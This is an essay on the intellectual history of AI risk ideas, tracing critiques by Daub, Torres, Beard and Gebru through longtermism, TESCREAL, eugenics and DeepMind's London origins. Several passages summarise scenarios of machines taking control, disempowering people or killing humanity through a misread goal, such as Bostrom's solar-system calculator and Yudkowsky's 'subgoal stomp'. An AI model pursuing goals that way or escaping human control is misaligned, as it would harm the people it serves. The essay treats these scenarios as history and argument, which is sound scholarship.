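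In their pitches, individual firms use this theory about how economies change over decades to praise themselves, leaving out its forecast about the end of capitalism and keeping only the feeling that the change is bound to happen. Daub argues that the industry then goes beyond accepting acceleration as inevitable and makes it "an ethical imperative", as in Facebook's old motto about moving fast and breaking things.

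His main example is Uber. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's short review of *What Tech Calls Thinking*, he says the company did not fundamentally change what it is like to hail a cab, but "managed to get rid of" steady jobs, unions and anybody else's share of the money. Many passengers who remember waiting in the rain would dispute the first claim, but his point about the word holds either way. If people think of the loss of steady jobs as a law of economics at work, they are less likely to ask who decided on it.

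Daub distinguishes where someone wrote an idea down from where other people later found a use for it. This chapter traces creative destruction to Schumpeter, who developed it at Harvard from Marx's work. Silicon Valley adopted a thinner version much later. In the terms set out earlier for the AI risk arguments, Daub is studying uptake and treats authorship as a separate question.

### Did anyone read the books?

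Daub's argument is weakest where it links old texts to new slogans. The programmer Tom MacWright (2021), who gave up on the book in frustration, complained that Daub says both that people in tech don't read these authors and that the authors influence them heavily. That leaves unclear how McLuhan's ideas reached them. MacWright also thought that Daub mistakes similar ideas for inherited ones. Finding Rand's influence in Pixar films or in the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the counterculture's guide to tools, makes sense only if she invented the idea that some individuals are exceptional or that people should rely on themselves, and she plainly didn't.

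Trutor's account of the book suggests an answer to the first complaint. On his reading, Daub thinks that Mark Zuckerberg and his peers gave little thought to intellectual foundations until their companies were so important that they had to "contextualize what they're doing", and then used whatever ideas were already circulating. If so, the ideas explained the behaviour after the fact rather than causing it, and nobody needed to have read Schumpeter to use a phrase that business magazines were already printing. This is believable, but it makes the ideas matter less. The reviewer in Dispatches' *Slipping Into Something More Comfortable*, a labour organiser in Oakland, went further, arguing that social networks care about platforms because advertisers pay for attention, and would do so even if McLuhan had never written anything.

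Thiel is the exception, because he has explained in an interview how Girard influenced him and the two were at the same university. That is far better evidence of influence than a similarity of tone.

Daub may also exaggerate how much gets lost. He mocks the product designer David Kelley for saying in a talk that technology companies had "climbed Maslow's hierarchy a little bit", a reference to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking of human needs from food and shelter upwards. Both MacWright and the Dispatches reviewer thought Kelley had used Maslow sensibly. Kelley's example was a Prada shop where customers could see and talk to each other by video while trying on clothes, and Maslow ranks company above clothing.

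Explaining ideas about technology through the region was already an old approach by 2020, and it came from London. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) described a new faith that combined San Francisco's bohemian culture with Silicon Valley's industry and promised that everyone would be "both hip and rich". Its believers, the essay said, shared McLuhan's confidence in electronic media and a love of free markets, and forgot that government money had built the internet and much of California. The essay also mentioned the Extropians, on whose mailing list Yudkowsky's institute would later announce a draft, as a West Coast "cult" that European artists and academics were imitating. Barbrook and Cameron taught at the University of Westminster and wrote the essay to promote a new master's course. Richard Barbrook had spent the summer of 1981 in California, but he told Schneider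 (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that in 1995 they were far too busy to do research in the Bay Area and relied on books, magazines and the internet. He still maintains that the mixture could have arisen only in 1990s California, and certainly not in Boston. He may be right, but reading about California from London gave them little basis for ruling out Boston.

### AI in the book and since

Superintelligence does not appear to be a subject of Daub's book. The publisher's summary doesn't mention it, and the reviewers for Current Affairs, City Journal, The American Spectator, Dispatches and Publishers Weekly don't mention the risk of extinction from AI, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Daub may still mention them briefly, but a critic can't cite the book for the origin of the AI risk arguments. It is useful for describing the culture that received them, which, if Daub is right, likes lone geniuses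 and believes that technology can't be stopped. People with those tastes might well be drawn to a story in which a handful of programmers decide the fate of the species, but they might equally be drawn, as many have been, to one in which AI makes everyone rich.

Someone could apply Daub's method to AI risk by tracing an executive's remark about superintelligence back to Bostrom's book and then to Good's 1965 paper. The result would closely resemble the chapter on disruption, since in both cases most of the writing was done outside California, where the slogan became popular.

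Daub published a sequel, *What Tech Calls Governing*, in German in March 2026 and in English that August. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires* (2026), he now thinks the companies have given up on persuading people and are "content to dominate". In May 2026 he discussed the book with Annika Brockschmidt on a podcast. According to the programme's summary in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), he argued that presenting AI as an unstoppable force of nature is a deliberate political manoeuvre to avoid regulation and democratic oversight.

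This repeats the argument about disruption, with AI in place of Uber. It fits an executive who tells legislators that resistance is pointless better than it fits the AI risk arguments. Yudkowsky wrote at length about how to make a superintelligent machine safe, which would make little sense if nobody could affect the outcome. Vinge comes closest to Daub's target, since he argued in 1993 that even frightened governments could not halt progress towards superhuman machines. But he was a mathematics professor in San Diego with no AI product for anyone to regulate, so the motive Daub describes can't explain why he said it.

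In an interview the month after the English edition came out, Gazetteer SF's *Adrian Daub knows what tech wants from politics*, Daub said that he is a literature professor and would not tell anyone what AI can and can't do. He studies the "language games" around it, meaning what the technology allows people to say about whose work has value and who deserves to lose a livelihood. He also said that the valuations of the big AI companies seem to rest on "downright apocalyptic claims about what this technology will one day be able to do". The word "apocalyptic" could easily mislead someone quoting him on AI risk, because he was talking about how much the machines will be able to do and didn't mention extinction.

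Separating the technology from the talk about it is hard, and Daub doesn't quite manage it. In the same interview he predicted that investors will eventually lose their nerve, that valuations will fall to realistic levels, and that companies will then use AI for some tasks and drop it from others. He may turn out to be right, but he had just declined to say what AI will be able to do, and whether the valuations are too high depends on that.

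## Torres's essays and histories on longtermism and extinction

Unlike Daub, who observed the technology industry from a nearby university, Émile P. Torres had belonged to the field they came to criticise. In 2017 Torres published a book defending longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In 2021, still writing as Phil Torres, they attacked it in two magazine essays that centre on Oxford and present Silicon Valley mostly as a source of money and admirers.

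Torres also wrote two scholarly histories of how people came to think about human extinction, one with a colleague. The histories are drier than the essays but more useful for learning who first thought that machines might be dangerous.

### Oxford in the 2021 essays

Torres began the first essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in the magazine Current Affairs, with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Tallinn had told an interviewer in late 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Torres wondered why an intelligent man would think this about climate change.

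A cynical explanation is that Tallinn is very rich and expects to be fine. Torres took this seriously enough to quote Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. But Torres thought the deeper reason was philosophical.

In Torres's account, longtermism grew out of the work of Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres also placed at the institute, developed it too. Longtermism then became one of the main causes within effective altruism, a movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time. Torres noted that the Centre for Effective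 Altruism shared office space in Oxford with Bostrom's institute.

The essay also shows how the philosophy could lead to Tallinn's remark. Bostrom had calculated that 10²³ people could exist if humanity colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Benefiting just 0.00000000001 per cent of them would help 10 billion people, so it looks ten times better than lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty. By the same arithmetic, a disaster that kills millions but leaves civilisation able to recover matters little compared with a small chance of extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines, so someone who believes both the arithmetic and those odds will put AI first.

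This explains well why longtermists care so much about AI, but not where the 1 in 10 came from. Nothing in longtermism implies that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control. The AI risk arguments also don't depend on longtermism, since a machine that killed everyone now alive would be a catastrophe by almost any moral standard. Torres traced longtermism in detail but said little about the machines. Torres credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with making the Singularity famous and quoted Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but did not mention Turing, Good, Vinge, Omohundro or Yudkowsky.

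Later that year Torres retold the history in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, again naming the Oxford institute. They called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". To a longtermist, they argued, a climate disaster that cut the population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe at the age of two. They also wrote that few people "outside of elite universities and Silicon Valley" had heard of longtermism, which is a claim about who knew of the view, not where it began.

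### Money and admirers

Torres reported that Tallinn and Musk had both given large sums to Bostrom's institute. In 2015 Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another existential risk organisation, which Tallinn had co-founded. Peter Thiel gave the keynote at an effective altruism conference in 2013. The next year he said that people spent far too much time thinking about climate change and "way too little thinking about AI".

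Torres wrote that these men had "parroted" the philosophers' conclusions. On this account, the ideas spread from Oxford to the technology industry, and the rich liked longtermism because it was what they wanted to hear. In this view, it gave them a reason not to worry much about poverty or moderate climate change, and to think they were better people for focusing on other problems.

The donations and the keynote are firmer evidence of contact than the similarities of tone that Daub often relied on, but they don't show that the philosophers changed anyone's mind. Musk had said that he worried less about present carbon levels than about the risk of a sudden, non-linear change in the climate, which he could easily have thought without reading Bostrom. "Silicon Valley" is also an imprecise label even for the source of the money, since Tallinn made his fortune from a European company.

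The institute's first money came from another source, James Martin, a British author and computing consultant. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learnt from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, and institute legend has it that Oxford seated the two men together at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute.

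### What "Oxford" means here

Oxford is a vague label too. Torres was describing one small research group, the Future of Humanity Institute, and its neighbours, not the university as a whole. The institute was hardly a typical Oxford department. Its former members recall in the *FHI Final Report* that it was initially set up for only three years. It lasted until 2024, and said in a closing statement that it had tried to shield its researchers from "ordinary academic pressures".

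Some of the main texts also came from outside Oxford. Bostrom was teaching at Yale around the time he wrote the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, and he published it three years before he had an institute. One of the most damaging quotations in Torres's Current Affairs essay comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. Torres mentioned the money Beckstead had overseen for the Oxford institute, but not that his doctorate was from Rutgers, in New Jersey. It would be fairer to say that longtermists came together at Oxford and did much of their writing there than that the whole view began there.

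Other critics who looked at the institutions also pointed to Oxford. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) described effective altruism as an "Oxford-based enterprise" and wrote that many longtermists were affiliated with Bostrom's institute. She later gave a different chronology that starts in Silicon Valley.

### The history written with Beard

The year before the essays, Torres and Simon Beard, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had written a history of the field. Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, divided research on existential risk into three waves:

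- The first wave, from about 2002, grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.
- Effective altruists dominated the second, which took up longtermism and brought in a great deal of money.
- Researchers in the third wave draw on fields such as disaster studies and pay more attention to how societies break down. Beard and Torres counted themselves among them.

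They did not mean that these were separate camps, and pointed out that many scholars had moved between them.

For the period before 2002 they went back to novelists and worried scientists. An expanded version, which Beard and Torres (2024) published in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, has 142 notes, and much of the evidence about machines is in the notes. These are the authors they credit and the details they provide:

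| Author and year | What Beard and Torres credit them with | Venue they give | Workplace they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 | First mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines | None for the essay, only for the 1872 book that reused it | None |
| Jack Williamson, 1947 | First mention of extinction by machines with the wrong values | *Astounding Science Fiction* | None |
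| I. J. Good, 1966 (their date) | AI as a threat to human survival | *Advances in Computers* | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | The danger that a machine's subgoal takes over | The Singularity Institute | The institute, but no city |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | A superintelligence given a fatal goal by mistake | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Oxford, from 2005 |

Butler wrote his essay while farming sheep in New Zealand and published it in a Christchurch newspaper. Being first doesn't prove influence, but Turing connects Butler to later arguments about AI risk. When Turing told BBC listeners in 1951 that machines might take control, he referred them to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked the essay. Beard and Torres missed this because they cite Turing only for his 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

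Beard and Torres's claim about Williamson needs correcting. In his story "With Folded Hands", robots built to guard people from harm take over every task and forbid every risk until people have nothing left to do, but nobody goes extinct. The story does belong in the history of AI risk, as an early one about machines disempowering people by following a kindly instruction too well, though not quite where Beard and Torres put it.

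Beard and Torres mention Good only in a note, as the source for the remark that scientists had identified AI as a threat by the early 2000s. They don't describe his idea of an intelligence explosion or mention that he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Beard and Torres write that he was "echoing ideas from Yudkowsky", and cite the 2001 text in which Yudkowsky called this kind of failure "subgoal stomp". So by Torres's own account, one of Bostrom's most important examples owed something to a self-taught writer outside any university, a fact Torres left out of the 2021 essays.

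The same history dates the founding of Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, but one of the history's notes cites a publication by the institute from 2001. The institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in 2005, so anyone who relied on that date would conclude that it started in California.

Beard and Torres also weaken the case for calling Bostrom "the Father of Longtermism", as Torres did in Current Affairs. They quote the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that, for a utilitarian, no crime could be worse than ending the human race. They also cite Carl Sagan, who calculated in a 1983 article about nuclear war that another 10 million years on Earth could bring 500 trillion more people. Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell, outside both Oxford and Silicon Valley, and was arguing for caution about nuclear weapons.

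Beard and Torres provide about half of what a careful reader would want in a record of who wrote the AI risk arguments. They give names, dates and usually venues, but rarely say where the arguments were written. They omit Vinge and Omohundro, though they refer readers to an online timeline of AI safety for a fuller list. They also do not discuss why a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. In the essays, by contrast, Torres says where the longtermists worked but not who developed the arguments about machines that they relied on.

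### The book on human extinction

Torres's longest history is *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2023). Routledge published the hardback on 14 July 2023 but printed 2024 on the copyright page, so both dates are in circulation. The first half traces the idea of human extinction from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present, and the second half is about whether and why extinction would be bad.

Beard and Torres gave four reasons why people were surprisingly late to take the idea of human extinction seriously. First, naturalists mostly denied that any species could disappear until Georges Cuvier showed that enormous fossil bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Second, before Darwin, most people thought humanity stood apart from nature. Third, religion supplied its own account of the end. According to an article on the same subject in Salon (2023), Christians found human extinction nearly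 inconceivable because God's plan required people. Finally, until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe.

Fear of human extinction is therefore much older than the technology industry and did not begin in California. Its history runs through European natural history and the atomic bomb. But that history is not the same as the history of fears about dangerous machines. People could fear comets and nuclear war for decades without seeing computers as a threat, and Williamson imagined machines taking over without killing anybody.

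### Torres as a witness

Torres published in the field for about a decade and, in some of that work, took the danger from AI for granted. In a classification of those who might destroy humanity, deliberately or accidentally, Torres put superintelligent machines with the wrong values alongside terrorists. Torres also spent some months as a visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre, which Tallinn co-founded.

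As a former advocate, Torres knows the literature and many of the people, and is unlikely to have misunderstood longtermism through unfamiliarity. Torres's changing use of a phrase from Bostrom shows how far their views moved. Bostrom had written that even the worst catastrophes in history were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Beard and Torres used the phrase in their title and opening, asking how people who had known only ripples could prepare for a tidal wave. In the essays of 2021, Torres quoted the same words as proof of callousness.

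It also has drawbacks. Torres had quarrelled with several of the people they were writing about, and some of the evidence comes from private conversations that nobody else can check, such as a remark by someone at the Oxford institute that existential risk was the most important concept ever invented. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the institute, complained in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres "often misrepresents longtermist positions". Torres's first-hand knowledge is of the 2010s, so they depend on documents, like everyone else, for what Good was thinking in 1963 or Yudkowsky in 2001.

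Those who replied to Torres mostly argued about ethics rather than history. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, answered a short book Torres had published earlier in 2021. He agreed with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thought that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had since given longtermism a sounder basis. Torres described the same succession of Oxford philosophers.

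Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-director of the Cambridge centre, made the most direct statement about origins in the comments under Belfield's post. He was angry with Torres, who accused him in turn of lying, and he stressed that Torres had only been a visitor at the centre, never on its staff. Yet he accepted that a small elite had shaped the field, and wrote that existential risk research, longtermism and effective altruism all began in "elite british universities" and in American communities such as the one in the Bay Area. He was in a position to know, but he was writing about three movements in a forum comment, and did not say which ideas came from Britain and which from America.

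## Gebru and Torres on eugenics and the race to build AGI

Torres's 2021 essays were about a moral theory and the rich men who liked it. Torres's next big project was with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Companies were spending billions of dollars trying to build AGI, and Gebru and Torres wanted to know how the field of AI had come to treat it as the obvious goal.

Gebru studied at Stanford, worked on the ethics of AI at Google until 2020, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, she recalled an acquaintance telling her some ten years earlier about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel had given the keynote. The acquaintance repeated the longtermists' calculation that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence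 outweighs everything else. She thought this was ridiculous but could ignore it then, because the people who believed it were on the fringe of AI. By 2023 they were funding much of the field, and she felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

The paper that came out of this, *The TESCREAL bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), appeared that April in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast for the website Tech Policy Press, that several of the papers had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping. They said the contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. Sympathetic reviewers are less likely to challenge a paper's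 weak points, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

Gebru and Torres argue that the "normative framework" behind much of the drive to build AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about their paper. This is a claim about the values that lead people to want AGI, not about who first argued that it might kill everyone. It names two countries but no region or industry. The AI risk arguments are secondary in the paper, which treats the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction as two sides of the same coin. Gebru and Torres argue that the people who warn of doom mostly want to build AGI anyway, and that the warning lets AI companies present themselves as guardians of humanity.

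### A machine with no job description

Apart from its claims about ancestry, the paper argues that AGI can't be tested as engineers test other products, against the job it is supposed to do, because nobody has settled what that job is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, lists four of the definitions that Gebru and Torres collected. OpenAI's is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", which a machine could lack and still meet OpenAI's definition.

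Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design proper safety tests for such a system because nobody can say what it should and should not be used for. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, by which time users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

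This is a good argument about what a developer can honestly promise, and it does not depend on any link to eugenics. It is less convincing as an argument that nobody can use a general system safely, because a hospital can test a general model on the one task it needs and ignore the rest. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built a system for that task instead. They use the history of eugenics to explain why so many people prefer the harder and vaguer goal of building a general system.

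### From Galton to the AI companies

Eugenics began in Britain, where the scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit their natural abilities, and that careful marriages over several generations could produce a "highly-gifted race of men". He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists encouraged supposedly superior people to have children and tried to stop others from having any. In the United States they often did so through forced sterilisation, which California practised from 1909 to 1979. Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

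The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. In a 1957 essay he used the name "transhumanism" for the idea that the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the data file behind Globaia's guide, Huxley develops transhumanism while he is president, but the essay appeared two years before he took office. This error doesn't weaken the link, because he had been active in British eugenics for decades by then.

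Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics by their methods. The first tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. The second grew out of genetic engineering and other new technologies, which offered hope of improving people within one generation and by their own choice. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in this second wave and connect it to the AI companies through six other movements, whose initials complete the acronym TESCREAL.

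Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving machines will soon cause a sudden break in history. Modern cosmism is the hope that people will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism, with a capital R, is a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better, often about AI. It has little to do with the seventeenth-century rationalist philosophers.

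Link by link, with the places where the main figures worked at the time, the chain looks like this:

| Link | People | Place | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics, 1869–1883 | Francis Galton | Britain | Quotation |
| Transhumanism, 1957 | Julian Huxley | Britain | Quotation; office in the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism, 1988 | Max More, Tom Morrow | Southern California, with an international mailing list | Mailing-list messages; shared membership |
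| Organised transhumanism, 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Britain | Founding role; quotation |
| Singularitarianism, 1991–2005 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil | Atlanta, then the Bay Area; Massachusetts | Founding role; funding; quotation |
| Cosmism, 2010 | Ben Goertzel | Washington area | Quotation; editing the first book on AGI |
| Rationalism, 2009 | Yudkowsky | Bay Area and online | Shared membership; funding |
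| Effective altruism, 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord | Oxford | Shared membership; a former member's testimony |
| Longtermism, 2017–2019 | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves | Oxford | Quotation; shared membership |
| AI companies, 2010–2023 | Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | London; Bay Area | Founding role; funding |

Even the Bay Area entries have ties to Oxford. Before he started LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays that founded Rationalism for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Bostrom's Oxford institute sponsored.

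The funding is easiest to document in the most recent part of this history. According to Globaia's guide, Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. Without that money, two of the leading AI companies would have started much smaller. But a donor's reasons can differ from a founder's, and much of the effective altruists' money came from people who feared AGI rather than wanted it.

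### What the evidence shows about eugenics

Huxley's essay came some thirty years before the Extropians, so Gebru and Torres need evidence that the later transhumanists took more from him than the word "transhumanism". Bostrom's 2005 history of the movement credits Huxley with the word. This shows that transhumanists knew of him and were willing to claim him as a predecessor, but not that they got their values from him.

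Whether transhumanism is a version of eugenics is disputed, though Torres said in the conversation with Gebru that people "uncontroversially" consider it one. Some philosophers accept the label "liberal eugenics" and argue that the old eugenics was evil because of its coercion, which they reject. Many transhumanists refuse the label altogether. Torres is right if eugenics means any attempt to produce better human beings. But if it means ranking people by their worth and deciding who may have children, Torres needs evidence about what transhumanists thought of other people.

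Gebru and Torres cite ugly messages from the Extropian mailing list. In 1996 leading figures on the list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, wrote in an email to the list that black people were "more stupid" than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the slur in 2023, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence.

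In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenicists' fear that less intelligent people would have more children. He added that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic engineering would probably make the issue irrelevant. But most people listing threats to humanity's survival would not have thought to include it.

Carla Cremer, a former member of the effective altruism movement, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a way of scoring people called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Someone with an average IQ of 100 lost points, and nobody with an IQ below 120 could earn any. Work on AI raised the score, and work on poverty or climate change lowered it. In his unfinished utopian novel, Galton also imagined people being assessed, with a set of tests they had to pass before they could have children.

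This evidence shows that some prominent people in these movements cared far too much about IQ and that a few held racist views. The thesis needs more evidence because it is about what motivates people to build AGI, and someone with repellent opinions about race may want to build it for some other reason.

The best evidence on motive concerns Goertzel. Gebru said she had expected the link between AGI and eugenics to be subtle, until she read the first book on AGI, which he and Pennachin edited in 2007. She found that he wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond humanity, and that the book called this "transhuman AGI". "It's a direct link to eugenics", she concluded. The link to transhumanism is certainly direct, but eugenicists wanted better human stock, whereas Goertzel hoped that minds would leave biology behind. Readers of the paper most need to decide whether designing humanity's successor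 belongs to the same project as breeding a better human race. Gebru and Torres think it does, because the people behind both treat intelligence as the measure of a being's worth and want a superior kind to take over. A sceptic could answer that eugenics did its harm by controlling people's bodies, and that building a machine need not involve that.

Goertzel gave the field its name, but he never ran one of the companies leading the race. The ambition is also more than thirty years older than the Extropians. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a summer workshop on machines that would perform "the most advanced human thought activities". Researchers promised too much, funding collapsed more than once, and for decades most researchers avoided such talk. Torres told Hendrix that without the TESCREAL ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about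 AGI right now". It is plausible that these ideologies made an embarrassing old ambition respectable again, but less plausible that they were its source.

Torres sees ideology as only part of the explanation. In the same interview, they said the profit motive was half of it, or perhaps less. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested because they expected to make money, but Torres thinks the founders of the leading AI companies started them for other reasons.

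### DeepMind in London

DeepMind, the oldest of the leading companies in the race to build AGI, started in London. One would expect it to have started in Silicon Valley if the race came from there. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded. Google bought it in 2014, but a Fortune headline still called it "UK-based" in May 2026.

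Legg is the founder who best fits Torres's account. TEDAI's conference biography, *Shane Legg*, traces him from the University of Waikato in New Zealand to a doctorate in Switzerland, then to a year at the Swiss Finance Institute and two at University College London. Before the doctorate he worked for Goertzel's start-up in New York, and he later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for Goertzel's book. His thesis won a research prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation.

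The thesis formally defines machine intelligence. Legg imagined putting a machine into every environment that a computer could simulate, scoring how well it achieves its goals in each, and adding the scores into a single number, with simple environments counting for more. The definition comes from the theory of computation and contains nothing about heredity or human groups, though a reader of Gebru and Torres might well think of IQ on seeing a single number. Legg wrote the thesis in Switzerland, two years before he had a company, and ended it with a version of the worry about AI, warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power.

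Torres told Hendrix that both Hassabis and Legg had "a fairly extensive history within the TESCREAL movement" before DeepMind. The record supports this for Legg, but the evidence for Hassabis is weaker. He had been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist, and has often said that games first made him want to build thinking machines. His main connection to the movement is the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran in San Francisco. Afterwards he approached Thiel at Thiel's mansion in California, and Thiel became an investor. Musk and Jaan Tallinn also invested.

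DeepMind's founders already had the idea and the plan by the time of that meeting, and needed only money from California. Hassabis has recalled that Thiel didn't believe anyone could build a great technology company outside Silicon Valley, and that the founders had to persuade him to let them stay in London. The meeting still gives some support to the regional reading, since DeepMind might not have survived without Californian money.

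Galton left University College London the money for a professorship of eugenics, and about a century later the DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg got to know each other there. The connection is a coincidence, but it shows how easily people can mistake a shared location for intellectual descent, in London as much as in Palo Alto.

### One bundle or seven groups

Torres says the acronym began as a way to save space. A sentence about Bostrom, for example, would have had to explain that he was a transhumanist, a former Extropian, a colleague of the leading cosmist, a strong influence on the Rationalists and effective altruists, and a founder of longtermism. It was impossible to do this for everyone else in the paper.

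But Torres soon came to think of the seven as one thing. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, before the paper came out, Torres compared the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. The human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. According to this summary, Gebru and Torres think the seven movements descend from the same eugenicists, share many members, promise a utopia and fear an apocalypse, are full of the same discriminatory attitudes, and have the same billionaires behind them.

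The grouping has some outside support. In the April 2023 working paper *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman called effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and said effective altruism's leaders and funders wanted to make transhumanism look like a natural next step.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, agrees that the concept has its uses. Yudkowsky thinks building AGI with present knowledge would kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks slowing AI down would cause deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. An outsider who doesn't notice the shared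 assumptions will find the disagreement hard to follow.

Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. In the June 2023 article, Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", which could include someone who only goes to parties with people from two of these movements.

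Gebru and Torres write that the ideologies drive the race although "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". That caveat covers engineers who have never heard of the ideologies, but not the people Brennan was talking about, who are inside the movements and accept some of the beliefs while rejecting others. Gebru came closer to answering Brennan in the conversation with Torres. She said that the last four letters, for Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, did not have to be transhumanist, and that all seven ideologies shared the urge to maximise some quantity.

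That description is sensible, but it creates a problem for the thesis, which links eugenics to the AI companies through transhumanism. The companies' closest ties, especially Anthropic's, are to effective altruists. If effective altruists needn't be transhumanists, the thesis needs evidence that eugenic values were passed on with the money and the friendships. Some people belonged to both groups at each step, but a belief can still be lost along the way.

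Yudkowsky is another difficulty for this argument, because he is as central to the bundle as anyone but wants governments to stop companies from building AGI. Torres replies that Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same utopia and disagree only about how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. That seems right, but then whether someone joins the race or tries to stop it depends on a factual disagreement rather than on the shared ideology. Brennan says much the same about Torres's quarrel with the longtermists. Anyone who believes that AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

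Brennan also disputes the argument Gebru heard about from the conference. Most people who worry about AI expect it well before 2100, and Brennan writes that hardly anyone has rebuilt their life around a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Where Silicon Valley comes in

When Torres mentions Silicon Valley, they nearly always describe it as a place where the ideas found followers. In the June 2023 article, they wrote of transhumanism's "ubiquity in Silicon Valley" and longtermism's large following there, and described Musk and Altman joining "other Silicon Valley elite" to start OpenAI. They traced the ideas' beginnings to Huxley in Britain.

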